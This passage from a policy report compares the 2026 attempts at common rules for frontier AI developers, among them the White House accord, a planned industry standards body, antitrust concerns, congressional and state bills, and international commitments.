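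Legislators could remove that incentive by specifying some of what the policies must contain. If the law required every policy to state the conditions for halting deployment, for example, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by leaving them out. Lehane hopes that states will converge on similar safeguards, which Congress could then adopt nationally. A federal law copied from today's state laws would help with the duties those states already share, but it would still leave each company to write its own thresholds.

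### The attempts of 2026 at common rules

Most of the common rules proposed in 2026 would reduce some of the differences and leave others alone.

| Attempt | Status in early December 2026 | Thresholds | Evaluations | Halts | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee statement, July | Request to the US government | No | No | Perhaps later | No |
| White House accord, September | Voluntary; six companies signed | No | Partly | No | Little |
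| Standards body, reported in September | Planned | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, for incidents |
| Paris call, November | Voluntary; ten companies signed | Perhaps | Partly | Partly, for failing systems | Yes |
| Amodei's principles for legislation, November | Proposal only | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request carries some weight because the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But they asked only for the means to slow development, so a company could agree with the whole statement without changing its policy.

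Such tools could still make existing halt commitments more useful. Anthropic's policy can require a delay only when the company has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it expects to lack that evidence in many cases. A trusted way to check what other developers are training, and with what safeguards, would supply it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that he would also like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

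### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

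The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor the abilities and alignment of models, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that models do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator.

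The accord should reduce differences in governance more than other differences between the companies' policies. Companies that have relied on a vaguely named internal body would need an independent committee with a clear job. The accord should also extend outside evaluation to companies that don't already invite it.

Its effect on the quality of that evaluation is less certain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. One company could give its evaluator six months and full access, another could allow two weeks with a finished model, and both could claim to have met the third layer. The evaluator reports to the board, so the public might learn little from either evaluation.

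The accord sets no thresholds and does not require companies to halt anything. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its most promising clause commits the companies to meet regularly and develop industry standards, which governments might later turn into law. If those meetings produced a shared testing method, they would do more to help people compare companies' policies than the four layers themselves.

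### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been working on their own standards organisation, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision and is funded by them.

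Most of the other details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A brokerage firm cannot simply ignore FINRA, whereas nobody has yet set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

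SAFA's planned functions would still address several weaknesses in the current policies. Li reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or leave them to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which some members think has too few resources.

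Common tests and incident reports would make results easier to compare. Specifying how companies carry out their promises might help more, because it could settle what a phrase such as "sufficiently minimised" means in practice. Thresholds would converge only if SAFA specified both which models need assessment and what must happen when a model does badly.

Li reports that the organisers do not expect Meta and many developers of open models to be in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The developers most in need of a minimum standard might therefore be outside the system, and three of their competitors wrote the rules they would eventually have to meet. Giving outsiders a real vote on the standards would help with both problems and answer much of Gomez's complaint.

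### Antitrust objections

Competition law makes cooperation between developers harder, and it is a bigger obstacle to common halts than to common evaluations or disclosure. Authorities are usually very suspicious of agreements between competitors to restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models could do that. Agreeing to use the same test for biological weapons knowledge doesn't limit what anyone sells.

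Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people might see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety.

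Antitrust regulators could remove much of the uncertainty without a formal exemption by issuing guidance that shared tests, incident reports and security advice are acceptable. They would keep the power to prosecute companies that use safety meetings to discuss prices or divide up customers. A law that orders every developer to halt under the same conditions would be legally safer than a private agreement to do so, because the companies would be obeying the government.

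### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

In September, Lehane wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress, and urged lawmakers to act before adjourning. OpenAI wants a federal law with common testing, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents, which would reduce the differences in how developers evaluate models and disclose information. It also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which would make developers' halt commitments more alike.

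Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, according to Berkowitz. That would replace the companies' separate halt commitments with a single mandatory halt, but it would not make their policies for less advanced models easier to compare.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as ways to slow down or restrain China. The bills are meant to protect the American lead, so they would do little about the differences between companies' policies.

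His own principles for legislation would reduce all four differences. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess risks when they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
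- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block a model above a given level of ability that did not meet the matching safety standards.

The last of these principles resembles the rule that Anthropic removed from its own policy, so the company's strongest commitment now depends on legislation that may never pass. For now, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Amodei also wants states to be able to go further, and opposes letting compliance with safety rules protect companies from lawsuits.

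On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills on outside assessment of AI that had passed the state legislature and awaited the governor's decision. SB 813 would establish a way to designate qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. The bills would make outside reviews more consistent but, as Lehane describes them, would not set a capability threshold.

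National rules can fail to cover developers based in other countries, which is one reason some governments want international standards. In November, Canada, France, four other countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies promised to permit some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and shut systems down when things go wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Mistral had not published the safety policy it promised at Seoul by June 2026, which is a reason for some caution about its new promises.

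Australia plans to go beyond voluntary promises. On 10 November, the government said it would require frontier AI companies operating there to publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet specified the penalties, the start date or the thresholds for which companies and models are covered. If those thresholds depend on what a model can do, Australia will have to define which capabilities are dangerous or, like California, leave that to the companies.
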